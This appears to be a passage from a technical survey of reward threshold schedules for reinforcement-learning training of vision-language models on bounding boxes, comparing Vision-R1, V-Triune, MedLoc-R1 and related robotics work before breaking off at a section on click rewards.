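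Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that potential-based shaping has the same effect on certain learning algorithms as starting them with different estimates of future reward. Advocates of threshold schedules hope that, similarly, the loose stage only gives the strict stage a better starting point. Experiments are needed to show whether this happens for boxes.

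### Vision-R1 tightens overlap and recall together

Vision-R1 (Zhan et al., March 2025) divides training into two phases. The reward is the sum of format, recall and precision terms. Recall is the share of annotated objects whose matched box reaches an IoU cutoff ξ₀. Precision is the average IoU of the predicted boxes, counting boxes below ξ₀ as zero.

Both terms also pass through the two-cutoff map described earlier, which gives no reward below ξ₁ and full reward at ξ₂ or above. The map applies to each box for precision and to the whole answer for recall, so a model that finds a smaller share of the objects than ξ₁ gets no recall reward.

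| Phase | ξ₀ | ξ₁ | ξ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Strict | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.9 |

The switch therefore requires each box to fit better and the answer to include a larger share of the objects. Suppose a picture contains four dogs and the model can draw boxes with IoUs of 0.95, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.55. The table gives the recall and precision terms for three possible answers.

| Answer | Loose phase | Strict phase |
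|---|---|---|
| All four boxes | 1.00 + 0.81 = 1.81 | 0 + 0.45 = 0.45 |
| The best two | 0.50 + 1.00 = 1.50 | 0 + 0.90 = 0.90 |
| The best one | 0 + 1.00 = 1.00 | 0 + 1.00 = 1.00 |

The strict phase reverses the ranking. Only two boxes reach an IoU of 0.75, so recall is at most 0.5 and adds nothing to the reward, and the model can raise its average precision by leaving out three of the four dogs. A stronger model wouldn't have this incentive. If its boxes had IoUs of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, listing all four would earn a reward of 1.91 in the strict phase, and listing only the best would still earn 1.00.

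Zhan and colleagues tested different switch points on Griffon-G, which was already good at detection, and Qwen2.5-VL, which was much weaker. Both models have 7 billion parameters. The table gives their COCO scores. AP50 and AP75 are average precision at the single thresholds 0.5 and 0.75, and average recall allows up to 100 boxes per image.

| Model and switch point | mAP | AP50 | AP75 | Average recall |
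|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griffon-G before training | 40.2 | 57.4 | 42.8 | 52.2 |
| Tightened after a third | 41.5 | 58.0 | 44.8 | 54.6 |
| Tightened after half | 42.1 | 58.7 | 45.3 | 54.2 |
| Never tightened | 39.9 | 57.0 | 42.6 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL before training | 17.7 | 27.3 | 18.8 | 29.8 |
| Tightened after half | 23.3 | 32.0 | 25.2 | 28.9 |
| Never tightened | 26.6 | 40.0 | 27.8 | 36.7 |

Griffon-G did best with a switch to a stricter threshold halfway through training. Without the switch, it found more objects than in any other run, but its mAP ended slightly below where it began. Zhan and colleagues attribute the drop to the many poor boxes it produced, which count as false detections. The strict phase suppressed these boxes but lowered recall by 2.5 points.

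For Qwen2.5-VL, tightening the cutoffs lowered mAP by 3.3 points compared with keeping them loose. It also lowered AP75 by 2.6 points, even though the strict phase rewards exactly the boxes that count at 0.75. According to Zhan and colleagues, the model could not meet the stricter standard often enough to learn efficiently. The model may instead have learned to leave out objects it could not box accurately, which would explain why recall rose by 6.9 points with the loose cutoffs but fell below its starting value with tightening. Counting the boxes per image in each run would help to separate these explanations.

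Vision-R1's largest reported gain over the original Qwen2.5-VL is about 50%, from 17.7 to 26.6. It comes from the run in which the cutoffs were never tightened, so it is evidence for the reward but not for the schedule.

The Griffon-G results support tightening, since the best scheduled run beat the fixed loose one by 2.2 points, but no run used the strict cutoffs from the beginning, so the results don't show that the loose phase was necessary. Switching after half of training beat switching after a third by 0.6 points, which suggests that a longer loose phase helped, but the table gives one score per setting and no estimate of the variation between repeated runs. A run that tightened the overlap cutoff and left the recall standard unchanged would also be useful.

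### V-Triune ends at 0.99

V-Triune, first described in May 2025 and later revised, uses a gated reward and a much stricter schedule. Its IoU threshold is 0.85 for the first 10% of training, 0.95 for the next 15%, and 0.99 for the remaining 75%. Even the first threshold is stricter than Vision-R1's final overlap cutoff for counting a box. If a predicted box is the right size but shifted sideways, the three thresholds allow shifts of up to 8.1%, 2.6% and 0.5% of its width. The last increase is only 0.04 in IoU, but it reduces the permitted shift to about a fifth.

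The V-Triune team tested the schedule by training a 7-billion-parameter model on only detection and grounding data. *One RL to See Them All* compares the runs on COCO images that contain several objects.

| Threshold | Reported course of training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 throughout | Learns quickly, then gets worse |
| 0.99 throughout | More stable, but learns slowly |
| 0.7, then 0.8, then 0.85 | Levels off |
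| 0.9, then 0.95, then 0.99 | Starts slowly |
| 0.85, then 0.95, then 0.99 | Best overall |

The main schedule also did better than the other two schedules and the fixed threshold of 0.99 on a second test, the negation part of the OVDEval benchmark. This comparison is more complete than the one in Vision-R1 because it includes a run that is strict from the start. But the results are curves without a table of final scores or repeated runs, so it is hard to judge how much of each difference is noise. The final V-Triune models have exact scores, but they combine the schedule with training on eight kinds of task, so the scores don't isolate the schedule's effect.

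Starting at 0.85 working better than starting at 0.9 is surprising if the stages had the same lengths in both schedules, because the two runs would then have differed only during the first tenth of training. An early advantage might disappear with more training, or it might last because the better model produces more passing boxes in each later stage. Final scores from several longer runs would show whether the advantage lasts.

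It is unclear what the model learns at a threshold of 0.99. As shown earlier, a box around a small object must match the annotation exactly to pass, though human annotators differ from each other by far more than that. If most groups give no location signal in the final stage, the model will change slowly, and a good model will tend to stay good. The schedule might then avoid the later decline seen at 0.5 partly because training on location almost stops. Some signal remained, since the run with 0.99 throughout did improve. Comparing the schedule with one that stayed at 0.95 after the first two stages, or stopped there, would show what the last 75% of training adds.

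The V-Triune team also tried an adaptive controller, which changed the threshold according to the model's success rate, and found no clear advantage over the fixed schedule.

### Why the loose run got worse

The V-Triune team blames ambiguous rewards for the late decline at a threshold of 0.5. In *One RL to See Them All*, example boxes from successive stages of that run become more accurate up to the middle of training, then drift among several coarse positions around the object. The team argues that all these boxes earn similar rewards, so training no longer pushes the model strongly towards the most accurate one.

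That explanation would suit a pass/fail reward, but V-Triune's gated reward still gives passing boxes a higher reward for a higher IoU. GRPO rescales the rewards in each group, so small differences between these boxes don't weaken the push towards the best one unless another part of the reward, such as the format term, varies more.

Weak differences would also explain a lack of progress better than they would explain a decline. For boxes to get worse, something else has to move the model away from accurate positions. Random errors in the annotations could do this if they outweighed the real differences between boxes, and so could unstable training. Verma's run with raw IoU, which had no threshold, also got worse after a peak.

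The decline in mAP could also have a cause other than loose boxes. Griffon-G lost mAP under fixed loose cutoffs because it produced too many poor boxes. The V-Triune examples follow only the largest annotated object in each image, so they can't show whether the model added false boxes or missed smaller objects. Plotting the training reward beside mAP would help narrow down the cause. If the reward kept rising while mAP fell, the model was improving at something that mAP doesn't measure. If both fell, the problem was more likely unstable training than a threshold that was too easy.

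### Rewarding more boxes first and fewer later

A schedule can also change the form of the reward. Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RT-RMOT*, train a 3-billion-parameter model to follow described objects through paired colour and thermal video. In the first phase, they reward the model for finding as many objects as possible. If H is the number of valid matches and S is the sum of their IoUs, the reward for the boxes is

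0.5H + S

A surplus box doesn't lower this reward, so the model can only gain by adding another guess. In the later phase, with K predicted boxes and N annotated ones, the reward becomes

S / √K + 2H / N

Suppose the model finds all three people in a frame, each with an IoU of 0.8, but also outputs three false boxes. The first reward is 3.90 with or without the false boxes. The second is 2.98 with them and 3.39 without, so training now discourages them.

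The later reward still allows a fair amount of guessing. If the model has found two of the three people, adding a third box raises the reward by 0.92 if it locates the last person with the same accuracy and lowers it by 0.21 if the box is false. Guessing therefore raises the expected reward when the chance of success is above about 18%. A larger exponent on K would increase the penalty for false boxes.

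This schedule has the same rationale as a rising threshold, since the model needs to produce useful boxes before training can select among them. But its first phase encourages extra boxes, whereas a loose threshold only allows them, so the later phase has to undo part of what the model learned in the first.

Yu, Jin and colleagues report results with and without the whole detection reward. HOTA is a combined score for detection and tracking.

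| Training | HOTA | Detection recall | Detection precision | Localization accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.98 | 3.05 | 14.29 | 75.52 |
| Without the detection reward | 11.16 | 28.44 | 9.50 | 76.34 |
| Full method | 15.53 | 20.15 | 22.78 | 75.53 |

The detection reward more than doubled precision but lowered recall by 8.3 points. Localization accuracy, which measures how closely the matched boxes fit, was almost the same as before training, so the improvement came from predicting fewer false boxes. The comparison removes both phases together, so it doesn't show whether switching rewards works better than using either one throughout. The paper doesn't state when the switch happens.

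### Choosing when and how to switch

All of these schedules change the reward abruptly. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026), a study of robot training, starts with a simple reward and later adds more terms, comparing an instant switch with linear and cosine-shaped transitions. The paper predicts that an instant switch will cause large changes in the estimates of future reward, which could destabilise training, and that a slow one will waste computation. It also suggests that a sudden switch is safer when the new reward includes the old one, because the two then push the model in partly the same direction.

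The concern about reward estimates applies less to GRPO. It computes its baseline from the current group, so a sudden drop in reward across the group doesn't by itself distort the advantages. The larger risk is that the pass rate drops so far that most groups no longer provide a training signal. Raising the threshold in smaller steps can reduce this risk, but each extra step adds a threshold and a switch point to tune.

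The change can be abrupt even when the rewards overlap. Every box that passes at 0.9 also passes at 0.8, but the box that compromises over the dog's tail goes from always passing to always failing when the threshold rises from 0.8 to 0.9.

Zhan and colleagues recommend choosing the switch point to suit the model. A strong model can switch midway, a weaker one should spend longer on the loose cutoffs, and a model that never reaches the required level should keep them throughout. They chose the point in their experiments by training each model more than once and comparing the results on COCO. Instead of repeating training runs, one can record how many sampled boxes would already pass the next threshold while training continues at the current one. This adds almost no work because the program already computes every IoU, and it shows before the switch whether the model is likely to earn any reward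 afterward.

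## Raising the threshold as the model improves

An adaptive schedule adjusts the threshold based on how many sampled boxes pass during training, so the developer doesn't have to choose the switch points in advance. In tests on bounding boxes, Yang, Qin and colleagues reported large gains over a step-based schedule on medical images with MedLoc-R1, but the V-Triune team found no clear advantage on everyday photographs.

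### How MedLoc-R1 decides when to tighten

MedLoc-R1 uses a pass/fail reward and starts with a threshold of 0.3. It keeps the results of the last 30 training steps and raises the threshold τ only if three conditions hold over this window:

1. The pass rate (the share of sampled boxes that reach τ) is high enough.
2. The pass rate is stable, meaning that its standard deviation from step to step is low enough.
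3. The mean IoU of the sampled boxes is at least τ + 0.10.

If any condition fails, the threshold stays where it is, and it never goes down. After each increase, the program discards the older half of the window and fills it with new steps, so that boxes from before the change don't dominate the next decision.

The threshold rises by 0.15 when it is below 0.55, by 0.10 when it is between 0.55 and 0.75, and by 0.05 from 0.75 upwards, to a final value of 0.80. These increases and the limits that Yang and colleagues give for each stage produce the following path.

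| Current threshold | Next threshold | Lowest pass rate | Highest standard deviation | Lowest mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.80 |

The threshold jumps from 0.70 straight to its final value, so the method never uses its smallest step, 0.05. It also never uses its most lenient limits, a pass rate of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.40, because they apply only at thresholds of 0.80 or higher.

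The condition on mean IoU becomes hard to meet towards the end. If a quarter of the boxes fail at a threshold of 0.70, with an average IoU of 0.5, the other three quarters must average 0.9 before the threshold can rise.

The stability condition can delay raising the threshold even when the model is steady, because it also depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. As the formula is written, each step scores the eight boxes for one question. If those boxes always pass or fail together, every step has a pass rate of 0 or 1, and an overall pass rate of 80% gives a standard deviation of 0.40, twice the limit. The standard deviation falls to 0.20 only when about 96% of boxes pass. If the boxes pass independently, it is already down to 0.14 at a pass rate of 80%. Real groups lie between these cases. Averaging several questions per step would reduce the effect of mixing easy and hard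 images.

Some runs may never have reached the 0.80 threshold. Mean IoU equals the area under the curve of Acc@t, as shown earlier. The part of the curve below 0.5 contributes at most 0.5, and the part above contributes at most half of the average accuracy over the ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Given MedLoc-R1's final test scores, mean IoU can be at most 0.87 on skin images, 0.795 on X-rays and 0.69 on ultrasound. Raising the threshold from 0.60 requires a mean IoU of 0.70, and raising it from 0.70 requires 0.80. The ultrasound run could therefore have ended at 0.60 and the X-ray run at 0.70, though this isn't proof, because boxes may be more accurate on training images than on test images.

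### Results on medical images

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on HAM10000 (close-up images of skin lesions), HEEL (X-rays of feet), and TN3K (ultrasound images of thyroid nodules). They derived the correct boxes from existing outlines and region annotations, sampled eight answers per question, and ran each method with three random seeds. The table gives the average Acc@0.5, followed by Acc@0.8.

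| Training | HAM10000 | HEEL | TN3K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 / 3.4 | 13.6 / 1.6 | 9.7 / 1.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 90.3 / 74.2 | 92.0 / 45.2 | 62.4 / 28.7 |
| GRPO, threshold fixed at 0.5 | 64.7 / 18.6 | 66.8 / 4.2 | 43.0 / 10.9 |
| GRPO, V-Triune-style schedule | 88.9 / 64.4 | 67.6 / 25.1 | 43.5 / 15.6 |
| GRPO, raw IoU | 92.9 / 69.3 | 74.2 / 11.5 | 57.2 / 21.9 |
| MedLoc-R1 | 94.5 / 76.0 | 94.2 / 47.4 | 66.2 / 29.6 |

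MedLoc-R1 has the best average in every column. It beats the fixed threshold by 23 to 30 points at an IoU of 0.5. Yang and colleagues call the fixed-threshold baseline "VLM-R1", but the VLM-R1 paper used raw IoU, as did Tripathy and Krishnan in the reward they modelled on it. The raw-IoU row is therefore closer to the published VLM-R1 recipe, and it scores much higher than the fixed-threshold row.

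Raw IoU also beat the step-based schedule on Acc@0.5 in all three datasets, by 3.9, 6.6 and 13.7 points. On Acc@0.8, it also did better on HAM10000 and TN3K, but its score on HEEL was less than half the schedule's. Of these two baselines, the one without a threshold therefore usually worked better on these images.

The step-based baseline may not be a fair test of step-based schedules in general. Yang and colleagues say they tuned every baseline, and they divide training into the same three stages as V-Triune, but they don't state the thresholds. V-Triune starts at 0.85. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model reached 0.8 on at most 3.4% of the test images, so starting at 0.85 would leave at least three quarters of the groups without a location signal. A schedule that rose from 0.3 to 0.8 at set times would be a closer comparison with MedLoc-R1.

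The advantage over supervised fine-tuning is small. At 0.5 it is 4.2 points on HAM10000, 2.2 on HEEL and 3.8 on TN3K. At 0.8 it is 1.8, 2.2 and 0.9 points, each less than the standard deviation of the supervised runs across seeds (2.2, 3.4 and 2.8). The published significance tests cover only the GRPO baselines. Yang and colleagues also value the written reasoning that their model gives with each box, which the supervised model doesn't produce, but the accuracy scores alone are a weak reason to spend the extra compute on sampling.

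Supervised training would also remove much of the problem that the schedule addresses. After supervised training, the model passes a threshold of 0.8 on 29% of the TN3K images, up from 1.3%, and on a far larger share of the images in the other datasets. GRPO could then start at a fairly strict threshold and still get a signal from many groups. No experiment starts GRPO from the supervised model, so it is unclear whether MedLoc-R1 would still help in that case.

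Yang and colleagues argue that raw IoU does worse because early boxes differ too little in score for GRPO to learn from them. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale of these differences, so small ones can still produce full-sized advantages. Something else probably causes the 20-point gap on HEEL. The gap seems real, since BoxMed-RL, a second recipe with essentially the same reward, scored 74.5 on HEEL. But Yang and colleagues also tested MedGround-R1, a GRPO method with a different reward and reasoning template and no threshold schedule, and it reached 89.5, so most of the gap can be closed without moving a threshold. They evaluated the models at step 1,000, so a low score may also reflect slow learning.

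On HAM10000, the 1.6-point gain over raw IoU is much less certain. The paper marks it as significant at the 1% level using a paired test over the three seeds, but this is inconsistent with the reported standard deviations of 3.17 for raw IoU and 0.89 for MedLoc-R1. Given those values, the differences between paired runs must have a standard deviation of at least 2.28, so the t-value is at most 1.2, but significance at the 1% level with three pairs requires 9.9.

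Two published examples help explain why the fixed threshold did so badly. On a foot X-ray, the model trained with a threshold of 0.5 drew a box around most of the heel when the question asked for one bone. On an ultrasound image, it drew the box too far to the left and too narrow. The IoUs calculated from the printed coordinates are 0.23 and 0.31, so neither box would have earned a reward. The model hadn't learned to pass 0.5 on either image, which is more consistent with sparse reward than with a threshold that was too loose. MedLoc-R1's boxes for the same images have IoUs of 0.84 and 0.53.

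MedLoc-R1 also makes large errors. Yang and colleagues describe its main weakness as imprecise edges around the correct target, but in one of their failure cases on skin images, the predicted box ends 125 pixels to the left of the correct one, and the lesion is only 55 pixels wide.

The method also worked on a different model, InternVL-2.5 with 4 billion parameters, which rose from 33.2 to 90.0 on HAM10000 and from 11.2 to 91.0 on HEEL. Larger Qwen models gained a little more at a threshold of 0.5, but the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions scored slightly lower than the small one on TN3K at 0.8. Blurred nodule edges may limit how closely any model can match the annotations.

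### Removing conditions and changing the pace

Yang and colleagues repeated the HAM10000 run with fewer conditions for raising the threshold. Dropping a condition can only make the rule easier to satisfy, so for the same model behaviour the threshold rises sooner.

| Conditions in use | Acc@0.5 |
|---|---|
| All three | 94.96 |
| Pass rate and stability | 90.86 |
| Pass rate and mean IoU | 89.72 |
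| Mean IoU and stability | 82.33 |
| Pass rate only | 88.32 |
| Stability only | 86.87 |
| Mean IoU only | 84.92 |

The pass rate seems to matter most, since removing it lowers the score by 12.6 points. All the reduced versions also score below the 92.9 scored with raw IoU, though the smallest gap is within the variation between seeds. An adaptive schedule with a poor rule can therefore do worse than no threshold.

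The smaller differences are hard to interpret. Adding the stability condition to the mean-IoU condition lowers the score from 84.92 to 82.33, while adding it to the pass-rate condition raises the score from 88.32 to 90.86. Random variation could produce this pattern. The paper also reports scores of 94.46, 94.96 and 94.26 in different places for the same default settings.

The results for pace agree with those for the conditions. A lenient rule with fixed limits and steps of 0.15 scored 71.5, a moderate rule with steps of 0.10 scored 83.9, and a cautious rule with steps of 0.05 scored 87.9. These runs changed both the step size and the limits, so they can't show which one matters.

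Another test changes only the step size, and its results conflict. A constant step of 0.25 takes the threshold from 0.30 to 0.55 to 0.80, and this run scored 77.1. In the supplement, Yang and colleagues test a step of 0.25 that shrinks to 0.20 once the threshold reaches 0.60. This version also jumps from 0.55 to 0.80, so it follows exactly the same path, yet it scored 93.1. Either the runs differed in some unreported way, or training was so unstable that one path can lead to scores 16 points apart. In both cases, the table is poor evidence that MedLoc-R1 works because its steps shrink.

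Two smoother variants replace the three step sizes with a formula. Both start with a threshold of 0.2 and a first increase of 0.2, then make the increases smaller as the threshold approaches 0.8 without reaching it. After four increases, the threshold is 0.68 with the linear formula and 0.66 with the cosine formula. On HAM10000, the linear version scored 55.7 on Acc@0.8 and the cosine version 72.8. The cosine version did much better despite its slightly lower threshold after four increases, so the final threshold can't explain the difference by itself.

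The number of samples used for each decision also matters. A window of 30 steps worked best, as shorter windows were noisy and longer ones reacted too slowly. Increasing the group size from four answers to eight raised Acc@0.5 from 89.1 to 94.5, but ten answers per group gave no further gain, at 94.4.

### V-Triune's two-way controller

The V-Triune team used a simpler rule that can also lower the threshold. *One RL to See Them All* defines eleven thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 and then 0.99. Training starts at 0.50. After each step, the program computes the share of boxes in the batch that pass the current threshold. The threshold moves up one notch if this share is above a target and down one notch if it is below.

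The team tried targets of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. With a target of 0.9, the threshold stalled near 0.85 and never reached the strict range. With targets of 0.7 or less, it rose to 0.99 too early, which the team says made rewards very sparse and training unstable. They concluded that the controller had no clear advantage over their three-stage schedule, since it requires choosing a target instead of a schedule.

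The speed of the rule may explain part of this. The controller can move the threshold at every training step, so it can go from 0.50 to 0.99 in ten steps. It has no window, no stability check and no range of success rates in which it leaves the threshold alone. The batch is large, so the measured success rate should be fairly precise, but the model has little time to adapt between moves.

The reported sparsity is harder to explain. With a target of 0.7, the controller lowers the threshold as soon as fewer than 70% of boxes pass, so the threshold can stay at 0.99 only while more than 70% of boxes have an IoU above 0.99, which would make rewards plentiful. A target of 0.1 could produce sparse rewards, because it allows a pass rate of about 10%. The stall near 0.85 is also surprising, because it implies that about 90% of boxes had an IoU above 0.85, while people who redrew boxes for Open Images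 had a mean agreement of only 0.87. Perhaps the program counted more boxes as successes than the definition suggests, or the threshold swung up and down instead of staying at 0.99.

The test metric was also poorly matched to the controller's purpose. The team tracked Acc@0.5 on the negation part of OVDEval, so an improvement in tight boxes would not have shown up unless it also changed that loose score.

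### Slower rules in robotics

Robotics researchers have adjusted success tolerances in similar ways for years, often more slowly. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026), a robot hand learns to turn an object into a required position. The program records whether the robot completed each of the last 500 goals. Every ten control steps, it raises a progress value by 1/2048 if more than 50% succeeded and lowers it by the same amount if fewer than 49% did. As progress goes from 0 to 1, the position tolerance shrinks from 2 cm to the final value for each object. Even with constant success, the full reduction takes 20,480 control steps, and a short run of failures barely changes the tolerance.

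Rules that only tighten the tolerance are also common. *DexPBT* (2023) starts with a tolerance of 7.5 cm and reduces it by 10% whenever the robot averages more than three successes at a check. According to the review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), the checks come every 3,000 environment steps and the final tolerance is 1 cm. Reaching it takes 20 reductions, while MedLoc-R1 covers its whole range in four steps.

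The best pass rate to aim for is uncertain. As shown earlier, GRPO updates are largest when half of the answers pass, but they shrink slowly on either side. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason, gives a formula for the total size of the advantages in a group. This total is still 80% of its maximum at a pass rate of 0.8, and 60% at 0.9. The formula alone therefore gives little reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.7.

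Experiments with a robot hand suggest waiting for a high success rate before raising the difficulty. *Learning Adaptive Dexterous Grasping from Single Demonstrations* (2025) varied the success rate at which training made the object's starting position more random. Requiring a lower rate let the difficulty rise faster, but requiring a higher one took fewer total steps to reach the same success rate at full difficulty. MedLoc-R1 also uses high pass-rate limits, 0.75 and 0.80. A high required rate works only if the model can reach it at the final level of difficulty, which noisy annotations make unlikely at an IoU of 0.99.

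A controller could also target useful GRPO groups directly, since the average pass rate is only a rough guide to them. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), which trains a language model and its grading criteria together, adjusts its thresholds for setting groups aside to keep the share set aside near a target. The equivalent for boxes would be to track how many groups have identical location rewards. The controller would also need to check whether most of those groups pass or fail, so that it can tighten the threshold if most pass and loosen it if most fail.

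*Accuracy-based Curriculum Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) chooses accuracy requirements based on progress instead of success, favouring the requirement at which a simulated arm's performance is currently changing. This worked better than choosing requirements at random, though random choice also helped. For boxes, drawing the pass/fail threshold uniformly between 0 and 1 for each question makes the expected reward equal the raw IoU, by the identity described earlier. The robotic result is therefore only loosely analogous to a threshold schedule outperforming raw IoU.

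Other recent work on grounding changes the training data as the model improves. *Learning Compositional Spatio-Temporal Video Grounding with Synthetic Curriculum* (2026) trains Qwen3-VL-8B to find described objects in videos, starting with the easiest questions and mixing in harder ones when the average reward stops rising. The reward uses raw overlap throughout, so the best box for a given question stays the same. However, the method requires difficulty labels, which the team gets by generating its own examples.

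### Why the two teams disagree

The strength of the starting model is probably the most important difference. At an IoU of 0.5, MedLoc-R1 beat the step-based schedule by 5.5 points on HAM10000, where the untrained model already scored 35.8. The gap was 26.6 points on HEEL and 22.7 on TN3K, where the untrained model scored 13.6 and 9.7. A weak model is more likely to fall behind a schedule that doesn't adjust to its progress. V-Triune used a larger model on more familiar images, and its team had already removed questions that the model almost never answered with an IoU of 0.5 or more. This left fewer silent groups that an adaptive threshold could fix. Three datasets are too few to establish a trend, but the pattern fits the results in Vision-R1, where tightening the threshold early helped the strong model and hurt the weak one.

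The final threshold also matters. MedLoc-R1 raises the threshold no higher than 0.80, while V-Triune's controller can raise it to 0.99, where rounding and annotation errors determine many rewards. Stopping at 0.80 or 0.85 might have avoided the instability at low targets, and the "stall" near 0.85 with a target of 0.9 would then have been intended.

A rule that only raises the threshold doesn't seem inherently better than one that can also lower it. The model can get stuck at a threshold it can no longer pass, so MedLoc-R1 needs cautious conditions for each increase. A rule that can lower the threshold can recover from a premature increase, but it also responds when the success rate drops for other reasons, such as a harder batch. V-Triune's rule differs from MedLoc-R1's in speed and smoothing as well as direction, so its poor result is weak evidence on whether thresholds should be able to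 fall.

The tasks and rewards differ too. Each MedLoc-R1 question has one correct box, so the pass rate measures how well the model places it. V-Triune also trains on images with many objects, where the share of predicted boxes that pass can rise because the model leaves out difficult objects. A controller would then tighten the threshold as if the model had improved, which encourages the model to leave out more. V-Triune's gated reward still gives more reward to better boxes among those that pass, so keeping the threshold loose for too long does less harm than it does with MedLoc-R1's pass/fail reward.

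Each team may also have put more work into its own method. MedLoc-R1 has separate limits for different stages, a tuned window and a tuned way of refreshing it, while the step-based schedule it is compared with has three unspecified thresholds. V-Triune compared its own carefully chosen three-stage schedule with a controller that has one adjustable target, and tried five values for that target.

An experiment could separate the benefit of adapting the threshold from the benefit of choosing good thresholds. A developer would run MedLoc-R1 once, record the step at which each increase happened, and then train with a new seed using the same thresholds at the same steps. If the second run does equally well, the adaptive rule is useful mainly for finding a schedule, but if it does worse, adapting during each run has a benefit of its own. Neither team reports such a test.

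### Measuring progress under a moving threshold

The training reward is a poor measure of progress under any threshold schedule, because the same boxes can earn a different reward when the threshold changes. We can see this by scoring the eight boxes from the earlier example, with IoUs from 0.15 to 0.78, at each threshold in MedLoc-R1's schedule.

| Threshold | Average pass/fail reward |
|---|---|
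| 0.30 | 0.88 |
| 0.45 | 0.63 |
| 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.13 |
| 0.80 | 0.00 |

The reward falls from 0.88 to zero although the boxes are identical. Conversely, a controller that holds success near a target can hide real improvement. In the grasping experiments, the success rate fell and then settled near the target while the difficulty kept rising, so anyone looking only at the success rate would have concluded that the robot had stopped learning.

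The same problem affects comparisons between runs. Yang and colleagues illustrate the benefit of MedLoc-R1 with a plot where the scheduled run earns denser rewards than a run with a fixed threshold. The scheduled run starts with a threshold of 0.3, which would give the same boxes at least as much reward as a threshold of 0.5. The plot can show that more boxes earn a reward, but accuracy scores are needed to show that the boxes are better. Choosing which version of a model to keep by its training reward is also risky, since the highest reward may come from the last step before the threshold rose.

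Developers therefore need at least one measure with a fixed threshold. The scoring program can record Acc@0.5, Acc@0.75 and Acc@0.9 for the sampled boxes, along with the mean IoU. MedLoc-R1 already computes the mean, since its third condition compares it with the threshold. The mean alone isn't enough, because in *Hi-Token*, training on raw IoU raised the mean while Acc@0.95 fell. V-Triune's standard training logs include IoU at a fixed threshold.

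Sampled boxes also depend on the questions in each batch and on the randomness of sampling, so a fixed set of held-out questions gives a cleaner curve. A separate test is also useful because a developer can't infer how often the model succeeds at a tolerance from the fact that the controller has reached it. In *Improved Reinforcement Learning Coordinated Control of a Mobile Manipulator using Joint Clamping* (2021), the baseline robot's tolerance had tightened to 10 cm by the end of training, short of the 5 cm goal. When the researchers tested the robots at fixed tolerances, the baseline succeeded only 72% of the time even at 50 cm, and less often at stricter tolerances.

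It also helps to record the share of groups with no location signal, counting groups in which every box passes separately from those in which every box fails. If the recipe discards these groups, the program has to count them first. A flat reward curve is normal under an adaptive threshold when most groups contain both passing and failing boxes, but if every box fails in most groups, the threshold is too high for the model to learn from.

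## Thresholds for clicks, time spans and documents

The argument for starting with a loose threshold and ending with a strict one relies on IoU having many levels and on a partly correct bounding box usually being a step towards a correct one. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train models that click on screens, find time spans in videos or transcribe documents. These outputs have their own quality scores, and the argument suits some of them better than others.

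### Clicks on a screen

Given a screenshot and an instruction such as "open the settings", the model outputs a point to click. The click works if it lands on the right button, so the natural reward is 1 if the point lies inside the button's annotated box and 0 otherwise. This boundary comes from the interface, so the developer doesn't have to choose a threshold.

Small targets make this reward sparse. On high-resolution screens, they can measure less than 10 × 10 pixels, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026). Suppose a model's clicks are centred on the target but scatter with a standard deviation of 30 pixels in each direction. The model hits a 200 × 60 button 68% of the time and a 10 × 10 icon 2% of the time. With eight clicks per group, 95% of the groups for the button contain both hits and misses, compared with 13% for the icon. The reward is also the same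 for every point inside a button, but this matters less than it does for boxes, because a click near the edge usually works as well as one in the centre.

Some recipes therefore reward clicks by their distance from the target. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Grounding for GUI Agents via Self-Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, train a model called SE-GUI with

r = (1 − d/d_max)², plus 1 if the click is inside the button

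where d is the distance to the button's centre, measured with the screen's width and height both scaled to 1, and d_max is the distance from that centre to the farthest corner of the screen.

Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-G²*, use a Gaussian, or bell curve. Their model outputs a box and clicks on its centre. If that click is Δx and Δy pixels from the button's centre, the first part of the reward is

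r = exp(−½[(Δx/σ_x)² + (Δy/σ_y)²])

where σ_x is half the button's width and σ_y half its height, so large buttons tolerate larger errors. This part ignores the size of the predicted box, but a second part, called coverage, compares the two boxes in both size and position.

The table shows the scores of four clicks when the target is a 100 × 40 button in the middle of a 1920 × 1080 screen. The last two clicks are level with the button's centre.

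| Click | Pass/fail | SE-GUI | GUI-G², first part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the button | 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Corner of the button | 1 | 1.91 | 0.37 |
| 10 pixels to the right of the button | 0 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| 300 pixels to the right of the centre | 0 | 0.61 | 0.00 |

SE-GUI's reward always ranks hits above misses, but the Gaussian gives the near miss a higher reward than the hit in the corner. Coverage doesn't change this order if the predicted box has the right size. The Gaussian also falls off quickly. At 300 pixels, three times the button's width, the first part is practically zero and coverage is only 0.01, so the model still learns little from distant misses.

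SE-GUI's results may not come from its published formula. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the released code uses 1 − (d/d_max)² instead. This version gives the two misses in the table rewards of 1.00 and 0.95, so when the group also contains a hit, it separates them far less than the published formula does.

### Whether graded click rewards help

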